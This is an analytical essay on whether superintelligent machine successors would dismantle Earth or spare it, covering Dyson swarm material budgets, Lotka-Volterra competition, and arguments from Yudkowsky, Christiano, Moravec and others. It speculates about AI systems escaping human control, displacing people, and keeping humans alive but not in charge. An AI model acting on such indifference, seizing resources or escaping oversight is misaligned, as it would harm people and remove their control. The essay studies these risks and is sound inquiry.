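Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* puts the area of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun at around 600 million times Earth's surface area. According to Wright, a shell one centimetre thick at that distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. At Mercury's distance the area is about a seventh as large, and collectors can be far thinner than a centimetre, so the mass a swarm needs depends mostly on how thin its builders can make the collectors.

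Wright puts the lightest sheet that the Sun's gravity can hold at 0.8 grams per square metre. Surrounding the Sun with it at Mercury's distance would take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of material, or about 1.4% of the mass of the asteroid belt. Iron sheet of an ordinary thickness, half a millimetre, would take 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, about 70 times the mass of the belt.

Peters's partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, enough to cover its area in a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly the thickness of the wafers in today's solar panels. He judged that the solar system contains enough silicon. However, Mercury is about 30% silicate rock, of which around a fifth by weight is silicon, so it holds only about a sixth of what the sphere needs. Most of the rest would have to come from a larger planet, such as Mars or Venus. Cells a hundredth as thick, which manufacturers can already make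 from other materials, would avoid this shortage.

The next table compares the possible sources of material. A body's binding energy is the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density, this is 3GM²/5R, where M is its mass, R its radius and G the gravitational constant. Earth's binding energy is a little higher than the formula gives because its core is denser than the rest of the planet.

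| Source | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (J) | Time for the Sun to give off that energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Under a second |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10³² | A week |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10³⁷ | 800 years (Dyson's figure) |

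Dismantling Earth is therefore possible in principle for anyone who controls the Sun's output, but not for a civilisation without a swarm. At humanity's present rate of energy use, supplying Earth's binding energy would take about 400 billion years.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for getting the material comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which proposes building a swarm of solar collectors from Mercury. The swarm would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy a civilisation could still reach, which Armstrong and Sandberg aimed to show would take about six hours of the Sun's energy.

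Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They would use the power to mine rock and metal and fling it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories in orbit would turn the material into mirrors, each focusing light on a small generator. The generators would beam their power back to Mercury to launch more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that half of that material can be made into collectors. Turning each batch into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and the mirrors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

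By these figures, each square kilometre of collector lifts enough material for about 140 more in a year, or several hundred in five years. Six of these five-year rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The starting number of panels matters little, since beginning with a hundredth as many would add only about one round.

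The 31-year estimate depends much more on the assumption that machines can do all of the work, including building more machines, without people or supplies from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this assumption by pointing out that living cells already copy themselves and that people have been good at automating tasks. They think such machines could plausibly be available within the next few thousand years. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urge people who predict Dyson swarms within a few years of automated AI research to think harder about what building one takes. That advice applies here because the 31 years begin only once these machines exist.

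*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* raises a more specific objection about heat. Near the end of the scheme, a large part of the Sun's output goes to Mercury, and much of it turns to heat there. If Mercury received all of the Sun's output, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate the heat away. The highest known melting point, that of a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, is about 4,000 K.

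If each joule spent lifting material also leaves a joule of heat on the planet, and the surface can be no hotter than 4,000 K, dismantling Mercury takes at least 53 years. If the limit is 2,000 K, roughly the temperature at which its rocks melt, the minimum is about 850 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If most of the rest became heat on the planet, both minimums would be several times longer.

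The same limit applies to Earth, and it matters more there because the minimum time to take a planet apart grows with the cube of its radius. Binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius, while the surface that sheds heat grows only with the square. At 2,000 K, taking Earth apart would take at least 17,000 years, and at 4,000 K about a thousand. The week in the table is a measure of energy, and machines on the surface could not do the job that fast. An asteroid 200 kilometres across could be taken apart in under a week at 2,000 K.

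Heat is therefore a reason to mine small bodies, and so is the small amount of material that thin collectors need. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that removing a small fraction α of a planet's mass takes only about 5α/3 of its binding energy. The share is larger than α because the first layers removed have to escape the gravity of the whole planet. A swarm of Wright's lightest sheets would need about a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass, so the mining could finish long before the planet overheated.

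A swarm built elsewhere could still endanger life on Earth by shading the planet or heating it. Dismantling Mercury to build the swarm would have little effect on Earth's orbit, since Mercury has only about a six-millionth of the Sun's mass.

### When would anyone want the Earth itself?

A small swarm of solar satellites would need very little of a planet's material. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched into orbit around Mars, that would match humanity's 2019 power use of 18 TW within fifty years of the start of construction. A swarm that size would be far too small to dim Earth's sky.

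The Moon could supply all the material for a complete swarm of the lightest sheets with 0.05% of its mass. Lifting a kilogram from the Moon takes about 3 megajoules, compared with 63 from Earth, and the Moon has no air to push through. Taking the same mass from Earth would mean stripping about 80 metres of rock from all of its land. No builder with a free choice would do that, but successors might do something similar if their factories worked only on Earth. This is the main way demand for matter could harm the biosphere early. Although the amount of rock is small compared with the planet, removing it would kill most living things because they live at the surface.

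Demand for Earth's matter comes much later. Successors who wanted thicker collectors, or huge numbers of computers, could use the asteroids, the Moon, Mercury and Mars, which together weigh about a sixth as much as Earth. Venus weighs nearly as much as Earth, has no known life and is easier to take apart. Earth would be the best rocky body left only after all of these had been used. Because Earth makes up about half of the rocky matter between the Sun and the asteroid belt, successors who needed rock and metal, and had nowhere else to get them, would give up about half of their supply by sparing it. By comparison, sparing Earth's sunlight would reduce a swarm's energy by less than a billionth.

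Successors could get these materials elsewhere, though, if their technology kept improving. Earth makes up about 1/450 of the planets' total mass. Astronomers estimate that the giant planets contain dozens of Earth masses of heavy elements, and the Sun several thousand. Earth's matter would therefore be most tempting after successors had used up the smaller rocky bodies and before they could mine the giants. Dismantling Earth would take at least a thousand years, so successors who expected to be able to mine Jupiter or the Sun within that time might leave it alone. Less patient successors might start on Earth anyway, since its outer layers would be available almost at once.

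Successors that want mass of any kind, as Taylor's do, would hardly need Earth, since the Sun has 333,000 times its mass. But taking half of the Sun would leave Earth too dark and cold for nearly everything on its surface, because a star with half the Sun's mass shines only about a twenty-fifth as brightly. A reader of *On Eating the Sun* objected that if people stay in charge, most of them will probably want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and that only something like a fanatical dictatorship would take the Sun apart.

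Even on Taylor's schedule, that demand would come thousands of years after the first swarm. The earlier threats don't depend on anyone wanting Earth's matter. Industry spreading over the land could do great damage before any swarm existed. Later, a swarm inside Earth's orbit would begin to darken the planet once it caught a few per cent of the Sun's light, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable it would be complete within about five years after that. Anyone who wanted a gap, mirrors or a shade would need to plan for them before the dimming was obvious.

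## Would successors and living things compete, live apart or depend on each other?

Solar farms and swarms would do most of their damage by taking light and land that living things use. Ecologists have studied such competition for about a century, and their models show when a weaker competitor can survive alongside a stronger one. Writers on AI who expect machines and living things to coexist have borrowed the ecological idea of a niche, the set of resources and conditions that a kind of organism or machine needs to persist.

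### Complete competitors

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in the same flask with the same food, and one of them died out. The ecologist Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the general idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist."

He meant that if two populations live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the faster one will eventually replace the other. He compared them to two depositors at a bank that pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes a million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor earning 2.01% ends up with everything, though that account needs about 140,000 years to become a million times the size of the other.

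Hardin thought that no experiment could disprove the competitive exclusion principle by itself, because if two similar species kept living together, ecologists would conclude that they had missed some difference between them. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, object that this makes coexistence look like a puzzle, when communities of many species are the normal case. In the studies they sampled, only about 41% of species pairs, on average, met the conditions for stable coexistence.

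In real environments, unlike in a flask, predators, changing weather and newcomers from elsewhere can all keep a strong competitor from eliminating its rivals. A planet covered in identical solar panels would have much less of that variety.

### A rival a hundred times larger

The usual model of competition bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked it out in the 1920s and 1930s. Stratton (2010), in *Case Studies in Ecology and Evolution*, writes it as two equations, one for each species:

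dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. A population's r is how fast it grows when it is small and has no competitors. Its K is its carrying capacity, the largest population its environment can support. α and β measure competition between the species. If α is 0.5, each member of species 2 reduces species 1's growth rate per member half as much as an additional member of species 1 would.

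To see whether species 1 can persist, suppose it has become very rare while species 2 has filled the environment, so N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂. Species 1 then grows only if K₁ − αK₂ is positive, so α must be less than K₁/K₂. Likewise, species 2 can recover from rarity only if β is less than K₂/K₁. Slides for a course at UNBC, a Canadian university, combine these two tests into four outcomes.

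| α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than K₁/K₂ | Less than K₂/K₁ | Both persist |
| Less than K₁/K₂ | More than K₂/K₁ | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| More than K₁/K₂ | Less than K₂/K₁ | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| More than K₁/K₂ | More than K₂/K₁ | Either can win, depending on the starting numbers |

Neither test includes the growth rates r₁ and r₂. According to notes from the University of South Carolina, α, β and the two carrying capacities decide the outcome. In this model, the competition would end sooner if successors doubled every two weeks than if they doubled every year, but they would be no more likely to win.

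Suppose living things are species 1, with a carrying capacity K₁ of 1,000, and successors are species 2, with a carrying capacity K₂ of 100,000. Living things persist only if α is below 1/100, meaning that each successor slows their growth by less than a hundredth as much as one of their own members does. If living things have no effect on successors (β = 0), the population of living things settles at K₁ − αK₂.

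| Cost of each successor to living things (α) | Living things that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 900 |
| 0.005 | 500 |
| 0.009 | 100 |
| 0.01 or more | 0 |

A rival whose members each do very little harm can therefore still win if it has enough of them. The model also assumes fixed carrying capacities, but successors could keep raising theirs by building more power stations and computers. If their capacity doubled to 200,000, the 500 living things in the third row would disappear too. Each doubling halves the harm that living things can tolerate from each successor.

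The gap could also be much larger than a hundredfold. A complete Dyson swarm would capture about 1.7 trillion times as much power as photosynthesis does. If the carrying capacities differed by the same ratio, living things would persist only if α were below one in 1.7 trillion.

But the model treats every successor as equally harmful, wherever it is. Successors far from Earth might have no effect on it, in which case their α would be zero and their numbers would not matter. Living things could also survive if they and the successors ran short of different resources. The ecologist David Tilman, whose work Simha and colleagues summarise, concluded that two species can coexist when different resources limit them. A forest might be short of water or phosphorus while the people or machines building solar panels were short of copper. If both are short of the same resource, the species that can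 survive on the least of it displaces the other.

### Room elsewhere

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that successors will mostly leave Earth. In a speech to a United Nations summit, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that AIs would realise that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space." He expected them to spread throughout the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light.

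He also argues that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in each other. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mainly interested in those like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians, for example, watch other politicians, and frogs watch other frogs. According to Teslarati, he thinks people should worry more about "beings that are similar to yourself and share goals", because competition between them can end in war.

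Darwin, in a passage Hardin quotes, expected the struggle for existence to be fiercest between closely related species, because they fill nearly the same place in nature and so need the same things. They can compete without being interested in each other or having the same goals. A tree shades out the grass beneath it without sharing any goal with it. Schmidhuber himself predicts, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, that users will give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans.

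He also told BCG that being smarter than ants does not make people kill them, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. A 2022 estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues put the figure lower, at about a fifth of human biomass. The comparison shows that a dominant species need not wipe out the others. Ants have done well, though, because people leave them soil, plants and scraps. People can also destroy ants without any hostility, as when builders pour concrete over a nest.

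The physicist Frank Tipler (2015) is more confident still, writing in *AI's Will Save Us All*, an essay for the website Edge, that "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back." He argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs will have the whole universe. He compares Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans began, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. The comparison weakens his argument, because descendants of the people who left did go back, as colonisers, in the nineteenth century. Tipler also expects AIs to colonise the Moon and Mars, or perhaps to take the planets apart, but he does not explain why they would not take Earth apart too.

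The economist and blogger Noah Smith treats living apart as a policy. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he compares guessing what a superintelligence would do to ants five million years ago guessing what people would do to their anthills. He is not very afraid, though, and suggests ways to reduce the danger. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes two of them.

One proposal is to let a fairly capable AI rewrite its own goals, so that it can make itself content without taking anything. He points out that as people get richer, they spend more on services and less on goods, and he infers that they burden natural resources less and less. That may hold for some countries, but the world's energy use is still growing. The AI also might not choose contentment. If it wanted to prove theorems, it could foresee that it would prove fewer once content, which would give it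 a reason to keep its goals. Gallow found that even an agent with random desires tends to keep them.

Smith's other suggestion is to "accelerate the development of outer space", which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people. If AI systems could get energy and materials there, they would have less reason to compete with people for Earth's. This would help most with the early dangers from solar farms and waste heat, but an industry that kept doubling in space would sooner become a swarm that could darken Earth.

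It might also escape human control. In a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions, the journalist Charles Platt describes how Hans Moravec thought this could happen. Companies would send robots to the asteroid belt, where energy and ore are plentiful and there are no rules about pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" could build everything else, including more robots. If a company went out of business, nobody would supervise its robots, and Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition would then make the robots ever more efficient, until they had turned all the local material into machines and were using all the available sunlight.

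Moravec expected few wars among the robots, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." That might protect the robots, but it would do much less for Earth, since a peaceful swarm would block as much light as a warlike one. Moravec's account therefore gives little support to the idea that distance would keep living things safe. His robots leave Earth, as Schmidhuber's do, but in Platt's telling their success eventually causes trouble for the humans who stayed behind.

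### The same light and the same ground

Ugo Bardi, who writes about resource limits, applies Gause's result to AI in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI system Claude. He says AI systems could displace people without hating them or even wanting anything. Developers copy the systems that work well and drop the rest, which is enough for selection to operate. Because sunlight is the most abundant energy on Earth, he thinks humans "risk being paneled out" of their farmland.

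Bardi expects a border to form between AI systems and humans, however. Trees outcompete grass for light almost everywhere, but grass survives high on mountains, where trees cannot grow. Similarly, solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and are less productive in rainforests and at high latitudes because of cloud, humidity, snow and low sun. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for humans. He thinks AI systems would put their limited resources into space before using that land, because a panel in orbit gets about seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on the ground.

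The comparison is imperfect because trees die above the treeline, while a solar panel under cloud still works but produces less power. With half the sunlight of a sunny site, Binder's plastic panels would take about three weeks instead of ten days to generate the energy used to build them. That is still an excellent energy return, so an indifferent successor could use cloudy forests, though they would be among the last places it covered. The border would last only if growth had moved into space before the successor reached those forests, and if the industry in space let sunlight through to Earth.

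Bardi also expects life on the human side of the border to be poor. AI systems would mine whatever ore people had left in the ground, and without it people might have to live largely by farming and by recycling the ruins of their cities. He doubts that people could keep their present technology or numbers. In Lotka-Volterra terms, humans and successors would coexist, but the human population would settle at a much lower level than it could have reached alone.

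Matter is a weaker reason to compete than light. Living things consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Machines need some of the same elements, and Binder's plastic panels need plenty of carbon. But limestone and similar rocks hold about a hundred thousand times as much carbon as everything alive. Successors could use the atoms in human bodies, as Yudkowsky remarked, but a shortage would not drive them to, because the same elements are available elsewhere in far larger amounts.

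They could not do the same with light. Leaves and solar panels both need area in the sun, and neither can use an area the other covers. Moving the panels into space would not end the conflict. By Wright's figures, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have about 4 × 10²² square metres of collectors, so each square metre would take, on average, about four millionths of a watt of the sunlight now reaching Earth. No single collector would do noticeable harm, but together they would take nearly all of Earth's sunlight.

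### What kills species

Ecologists can check the theory against the thousands of plants and animals that people have carried to new places. The results favour those who expect coexistence. *Biotic Globalization* (Davis 2003) concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss, predation and disease. Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla pointed out in 2004 that introduced species often spread while people are destroying the habitat, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused an extinction.

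The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines examined every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an introduced species (New York Times, 2008). Predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of them. The Nile perch, which people introduced to Lake Victoria in 1954 for food, began wiping out the native fish by eating them. Sax and Gaines found little sign that competition caused extinctions. According to Sax, a predator can eat its prey everywhere the prey lives, but a competitor usually has the advantage only in some places, so the native species can survive elsewhere.

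Part of this result may come from the short record. Most introductions happened within the last few centuries, while Hardin's bank shows that a slight advantage can take many thousands of years to have a clear effect. Introduced species are also ordinary organisms, which have to breed, feed and die like the natives. None has ever had a hundred times the carrying capacity of the species it competed with, so the record is weak evidence about such uneven competition.

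The more serious problem is that successors might harm other species less through competition than through the other causes on Davis's list. People have exterminated many species by clearing forests, draining marshes, hunting and introducing rats, but seldom by eating the same food. If successors cleared a forest for solar panels, they would destroy a habitat, and species there would die even if they needed nothing the panels used.

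Machine successors might also want to change Earth's environment. Oxygen and water corrode metal, dust dirties solar panels, and computers take less energy to cool in cold air. Successors who planned to stay on Earth would therefore have reasons to make it drier and colder and to remove its oxygen, although thicker coatings would often be easier than a new atmosphere. Organisms have transformed the atmosphere before. Over two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to many other microbes of the time. Descendants of those other microbes survive in mud and in animals' guts, where oxygen does not reach.

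### Data centres on the ground and in orbit

Today's AI systems already share small amounts of resources with living things. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres, most of which did other work besides AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That was an average of about 47 gigawatts, or 1.5% of all electricity and about 0.25% of all human energy use. By Kleidon's figures for solar panels, supplying that much power would take about 1,000 square kilometres of barren land, less than half the area of Luxembourg.

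Water use is small too, nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than a thousandth of what the country's farms take for irrigation. But a large data centre can still strain a dry town's supply.

Data centres' energy use is growing, though, and the agency expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. If it kept growing at the rate this forecast implies, it would match humanity's total energy use today in a little over 40 years, or in under nine if it doubled every year.

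Several companies plan to put some of this computing in orbit. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, predicted in October 2025 that there would be gigawatt-sized data centres in space within 10 to 20 years. The next month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

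Cost is the main obstacle to putting data centres in orbit. Google's engineers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before launching and running a data centre in orbit cost roughly as much as the energy for one on Earth. They thought prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s.

The launch price matters so much because launching the equipment can cost more than the electricity it saves. A one-kilowatt chip such as Nvidia's B200 uses around $600 worth of electricity a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. In orbit that electricity would be free, but the equipment has to be launched. If each kilogram of satellite supplies 25 W, a kilowatt takes roughly 40 kilograms, which costs $60,000 to launch at $1,500 a kilogram, about the lowest price today. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost $8,000, or $1,600 a year over five years, still more than the electricity.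 At that price, only a much lighter satellite, supplying about 100 W per kilogram, would bring the launch cost down to $400 a year.

The chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so electricity is a small part of the total cost wherever the chip runs, and saving electricity is a weak reason to leave Earth. Delays in getting land, permits and grid connections are probably a stronger reason. If so, local resistance to data centres might do more than cheap sunlight to bring about Smith's proposal, as long as people decide where the machines go.

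### What machines might need from life

Machines might leave living things alone because the machines depended on them. The Lotka-Volterra equations can describe this with a negative α or β, which means that each member of one species helps the other species. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (2019) explains that weak mutual help leads to stable coexistence, much as weak competition does.

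If living things help successors while successors harm them, β is negative and α is positive, and living things still persist only if α is below K₁/K₂. Being useful to successors protects living things only if successors recognize what they are about to lose and act in time. Nineteenth-century Americans ate enormous numbers of passenger pigeons but hunted them to extinction.

At first, successors would need people to do physical work. In a podcast episode that Rodriguez summarised, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that superintelligent AI would at some point be held back by its inability to act directly on the physical world. He expected it to pour resources into building robots, for example by converting car factories, and to create a robot economy within months.

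Even without such a rapid change, successors might depend on people only briefly. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, and the world has about 3.7 billion workers. If one robot could replace one worker, which today's robots are far from doing, the number of robots would have to double about ten times to replace everyone. That would take about ten years at one doubling a year, or between five and six years on Forethought's schedule. During that time successors would have a reason to keep people alive, though not to leave them in charge. They would also have to keep the crops that feed people, but they could clear every forest that nobody farmed.

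**Cooling.** The British scientist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings regulate the planet together. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he argued that "cyborgs", electronic beings that design and build themselves, would continue to need the organic world to keep Earth cool as the Sun slowly brightens. He thought this need would prevent war between humans and machines.

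Living things cool the planet. Carbon dioxide reacts with rock and eventually ends up in sediment, and plants and microbes speed this up by breaking rock into soil. David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated in 1989 that a lifeless Earth would be 15 to 45 °C warmer, depending on the size of this effect. But if life disappeared, that warming would take a very long time. Volcanoes release roughly 100 million tonnes of carbon a year and the air holds about 900 billion tonnes, so doubling that amount would take about 9,000 years even if none were removed. Burning every land plant would act faster, adding about half as much carbon dioxide as the air holds now. By the usual estimate, that would eventually warm Earth by about 1.7 °C, which would have little effect on machines.

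Successors would not need plants to protect them from a brighter Sun either. The Sun brightens by about 10% every billion years. A thin shade in space that blocked a tenth of the sunlight would weigh about 150 million tonnes, or roughly a month of world steel production. Successors living in space would not need Earth to stay cool.

Lovelock did not expect the peace between machines and living things to last. He wrote that the machines would need organic life "initially at least", and that the new age would mark the end of nearly four billion years of biology on Earth. According to Powell's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, he thought AIs might eventually remake the planet to suit synthetic life, possibly killing people. He also thought cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. In one year, such a mind could do 10,000 years' worth of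 human thinking about how to replace plants, which makes the machines' dependence on organic life look even shorter.

Bardi suggests that living cells might make some organic compounds better than any factory in space, and that computers built from living neurons might be worth having because they use so little energy. He thinks this would give AI systems a reason to keep Earth's climate stable. But cells grown in tanks would serve both purposes without a wild ecosystem, as bakers' yeast has for thousands of years.

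Living things might also be worth studying. A 2017 headline in The Hindu gives Schmidhuber's view as *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, which seems to conflict with his claim that AIs will mostly ignore people. Perhaps both are true at different times. He described artificial curiosity to BCG as a drive to do experiments that reveal something the agent did not already know. An AI with that drive would be interested in living things only while it could still learn from them.

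How long that took would depend on how much detail it wanted. Genomes need very little storage space. Biologists often estimate that there are around nine million species of plants, animals, fungi and other complex organisms. If each genome had a billion letters, at two bits a letter, together they would take up about two million gigabytes, or a little over a hundred large hard drives. Tipler expects uploaded people who want to preserve the biosphere to take it with them as software.

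A genome does not record how an animal behaves, what it learned from its parents or what lives in its gut, and scientists have not yet described most species. A curious successor would therefore lose a lot of knowledge by burning forests before it had studied them. Successors unsure what they might later want to know would have a reason to keep living things indefinitely, because nobody can observe an extinct community. But they might be satisfied with samples. Lovelock thought cyborgs might put live humans on show, as Kew Gardens in London does with plants. Kew covers a little over one square kilometre, and its collections do not depend on the forests their plants came from.

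## If sparing Earth costs almost nothing, would successors spare it?

Machines might not need living things for long, but they would give up very little by leaving them alone. Even that small loss would count against sparing Earth if successors saw nothing to gain from it, so a great deal depends on whether they would have at least a slight reason to spare it.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In 2024 Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would keep the sunlight that now reaches Earth for itself unless it cared about something on Earth that needed it. He was answering an argument popular with "effective accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. He compares a superintelligence to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰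 of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's money is $77.18. Arnault could easily send that to anyone who asked, but he doesn't, because he has no reason to.

Yudkowsky meant the comparison narrowly. Arnault may give plenty to charity, and he could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but having $170 billion doesn't make him want to. Giving at random would not help either. His money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and he could spend it on far more things than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

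A successor that wanted to keep people alive could feed everybody without leaving Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that Earth receives. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system has very little bearing on whether successors would spare Earth, because an indifferent successor would take Earth's sunlight anyway.

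The comparison is imperfect because Arnault is declining to give a stranger money, whereas successors would be taking sunlight that living things already use. Rich people rarely steal from strangers, some because they fear the police or care about their reputation, and others because they think stealing is wrong. A successor with no equals would have nothing to fear, so its restraint would have to come from something like conscience. Sparing Earth would still depend on the successor wanting to, as Yudkowsky says, but leaving people alone takes less goodwill than giving them things.

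Soares's point that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere depends on the same indifference. Even a little extra energy would let it think, build or launch spacecraft slightly sooner, and reach galaxies it would otherwise miss.

### Why trade might not protect people

People could try to pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault valued a cookie at more than $77, he would buy one from a shop for less.

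People who hope successors would trade with humans often appeal to comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
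| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours for 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Trading a hot dog for anything between 1.5 and 2.25 buns therefore benefits both countries. At two buns per hot dog, Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, which saves Freedonia an hour of work and Sylvania five.

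Ricardo compares trading with not trading, but Freedonia might also be able to take Sylvania's land. It would gain by doing so if it could produce more on the land than Sylvania was offering to sell. Yudkowsky's examples are the European colonists who took land from Native Americans, and the horses that were sent to glue factories once there were cars. A horse could still do some useful work in 1930, but often not enough to cover the cost of its hay.

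People's work could become worth less than their food, as happened to horses. If crops store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, feeding one person takes about 10,000 W of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity could run 100 minds on hardware as efficient as the brain. A person's work would then have to be worth as much as that of 100 such minds to earn their food. Nobody has built such hardware yet, but a modest improvement in it would hurt people's position, despite Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage.

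Soares goes further and says that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. He suggests that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses. If so, trade would protect people only while successors had no more efficient way to get what people provided.

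### What a month costs

In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano asked Soares to put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the places where they live. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought it would be only hours or days on MIRI's view of how fast AI will develop. He called the energy from burning the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

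A delay would leave successors with fewer galaxies to reach, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region holding about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region, called the reachable universe, shrinks by about one light year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3/(16.5 billion), which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year.

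| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.02 | 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) |
| 1 month | 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 years | 15 | 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) |

Christiano's range therefore covers delays from about two days to about five years. A successor that stopped industrial growth on Earth before the growth did serious harm might lose two months to five years, which is within that range. Even a five-year delay would reduce what the successor could eventually obtain by only about a billionth.

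For a successor, the delay caused by sparing Earth matters far more than the lost sunlight. Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Ord puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at 10²¹ or more. A successor that settled other galaxies would therefore give up less than one part in 10³⁰ of its resources by leaving Earth its sunlight for good.

The galaxy figures are upper limits on what successors would lose by waiting. They are based on spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light and cannot leave until the industry on Earth has finished growing. At a tenth of that speed, successors could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, and a year's delay would put about 0.003 of a galaxy out of reach, though the share of reachable galaxies lost would be much the same. A successor that already had machines on the Moon or Mercury could launch from there.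 Ord also warns that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space is not accelerating as that model predicts, successors might lose much less by waiting.

Ord doesn't think humanity needs to hurry, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what followed by one part in five billion. A patient successor with even a slight interest in getting things right could reason the same way.

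### Does indifference settle it?

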